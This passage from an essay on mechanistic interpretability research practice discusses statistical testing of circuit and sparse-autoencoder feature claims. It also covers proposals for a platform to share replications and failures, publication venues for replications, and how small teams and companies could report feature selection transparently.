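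Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and on GPT-2 Small, but not on sparse autoencoder features. The GPT-2 test measured how well restoring the normal activations of 13 components recovered the model's ability to complete a sentence with the right name. Establishing that the model recovered at least 90 percent of this ability, on average, took 1,875 trials with the simple intervals and 102 with the bets.

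The method also lets researchers run more trials of the interventions that seem likely to fail. They give these trials less weight, in proportion to how much they oversample them, which keeps the average unbiased. In Asiaee's experiments this brought little benefit. Showing that a poor simplified network scored below 0.70 took a median of 118 trials with adaptive sampling, which is guided by earlier failures, and 88 with random sampling, although adaptive sampling was faster in three of five runs. Confirming a good score took 3,800 trials with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with random sampling.

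All of this assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the stated collection and that the score, inputs and interventions stay as the researcher defined them. A steering team could therefore keep adding prompts until its interval was narrow enough, but it couldn't change the coefficient or the judge halfway through. These definitions can change the result a great deal. One simplified version of the digit network agreed with the original on 98 percent of trials when Asiaee swapped a tenth of its units between two images, but on only 56 percent when he swapped half. Asiaee also says that the method cannot show whether a score measures the right thing, so a precise interval around a judge's ratings is of little use if the judge gives high ratings to broken text.

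Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster for a 2026 workshop, describes a method that switches features off and tests whether the model depends on them. It controls the false discovery rate over a large dictionary and lets researchers stop testing at any time. The method suits a paper about causal features better than knockoffs do, but a feature that the model depends on may still not steer it in the way its label suggests.

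### A permanent place for comments and partial results

Lan and colleagues doubt that better papers are enough, because much of what researchers know about a result never gets into a paper. Their main example is a dispute about small networks trained on group operations (rules for combining two elements, such as adding hours on a clock). Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) explained these networks in contradictory ways, and both papers passed peer review. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues found that each explanation was partly right and that the two had been impossible to compare because the papers used different methods.

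Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, failures, criticisms and unfinished experiments, and where others can comment on them or continue them at any time. Users would also debate a set of guidelines there, which experts would check. A third proposal is a system for recording which experiments, plots and assumptions each claim depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would warn everyone following the claim.

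The third proposal, to link each claim to the experiment behind it, would have made two outdated claims in sparse autoencoder research easier to notice. One is the number in the title of Aizi's post, and the other is Smith and colleagues' summary of Kantamneni and colleagues' results.

The group-operations example supports the platform less well. A third paper resolved the dispute within about two years without any platform, and this required new research, not just better organisation of existing comments. A platform might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but Lan and colleagues have no evidence of this and say they haven't gathered any users yet.

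The work would mostly take up experts' time, because somebody has to verify accounts, remove spam, settle arguments about guidelines and trace long chains of claims. Lan and colleagues want AI agents to do some of the tracing, but people would have to check for invented links. Lan and colleagues also admit that researchers currently gain little prestige from checking other people's work. They hope that GitHub-style public profiles listing a person's reviews and replications would change this. A paper could also satisfy every guideline and still be wrong, and they warn against treating the guidelines as proof of quality.

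They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by asking only for minimal ones that researchers can revise. One precedent they cite is MIAME, a 2001 standard that specifies the minimum a paper must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. A similar short list of required information may be an easier place to start, because journals and conferences can adopt one without first building a platform.

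### Where to publish a replication or a failure

Several conferences and workshops already invite such work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that a long-running reproducibility challenge is now an official track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The organisers value failed and partly failed reproductions as much as successful ones, provided that researchers clearly explain what they tried and found. The track covers all of machine learning, and suitable topics include studies of whether a claim holds beyond the original paper and reviews of several related papers together.

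BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, has a special track for reproducing established interpretability results. According to its *Call for Papers*, these papers can have up to six pages plus references and must be anonymized for double-blind review. The deadline for direct submissions in 2026 was 17 July.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is less formal. Its *Reminder* (2025) explicitly welcomed "rigorous replications, critiques" for that year's event at NeurIPS. Its *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invited work on all aspects of the subject, at any stage, for the 2026 event at ICML, another large conference. The 2026 event was non-archival, so authors could submit the same work elsewhere.

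A replication like Ronge and colleagues' would suit any of these venues. A new negative result, such as Google DeepMind's finding about harmful intent, would fit best at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop because it does not reproduce an earlier study. Ordinary failures within a successful study, such as the 31 features that didn't steer in the worked example, belong in the paper itself or its appendix, since none of these venues is meant for them.

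### Small teams and closed models

The rules that reveal selection most directly also take the least work to follow. Counting attempts takes little effort if the software saves every steering run with its feature, coefficient, prompt and output. Drawing 40 features at random takes no longer than choosing 40. Small teams can also use the statistical methods, since Enkhbayar and Asiaee each wrote their papers alone and used small models.

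Strong baselines and several seeds are more of a burden. A team that uses a public dictionary may be unable to retrain it, and requiring several seeds in every paper would exclude many students and independent researchers. Letting them limit their claims would be more reasonable, as the team in the worked report did by saying it had tested one dictionary. Lan and colleagues similarly say that if a team can't run a recommended test, the paper should state how uncertain that leaves the claim. Large laboratories have less excuse, especially when they recommend a method for safety.

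Companies can report how many features their researchers searched for, how many prompts they tried and what share succeeded while revealing very little about the model. They have good reasons to withhold some other material. Anthropic could not have published the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary in a form that others could run without also giving them access to the model's activations. It might also want to withhold some texts, such as those that activate a feature for biological weapons.

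A company could go further and let outsiders choose the sample. It would publish the number of live features in a dictionary and its rule for judging them, and an independent group would then draw 100 feature numbers at random. The company would run the test and publish all 100 results, withholding the texts for dangerous features but still counting those features in the results. Outsiders would have to trust the company to report the results truthfully, but it could no longer improve them by leaving some out. The company could also run the same test on an open model and release everything from that run, so that others could at least check the code and the judge.
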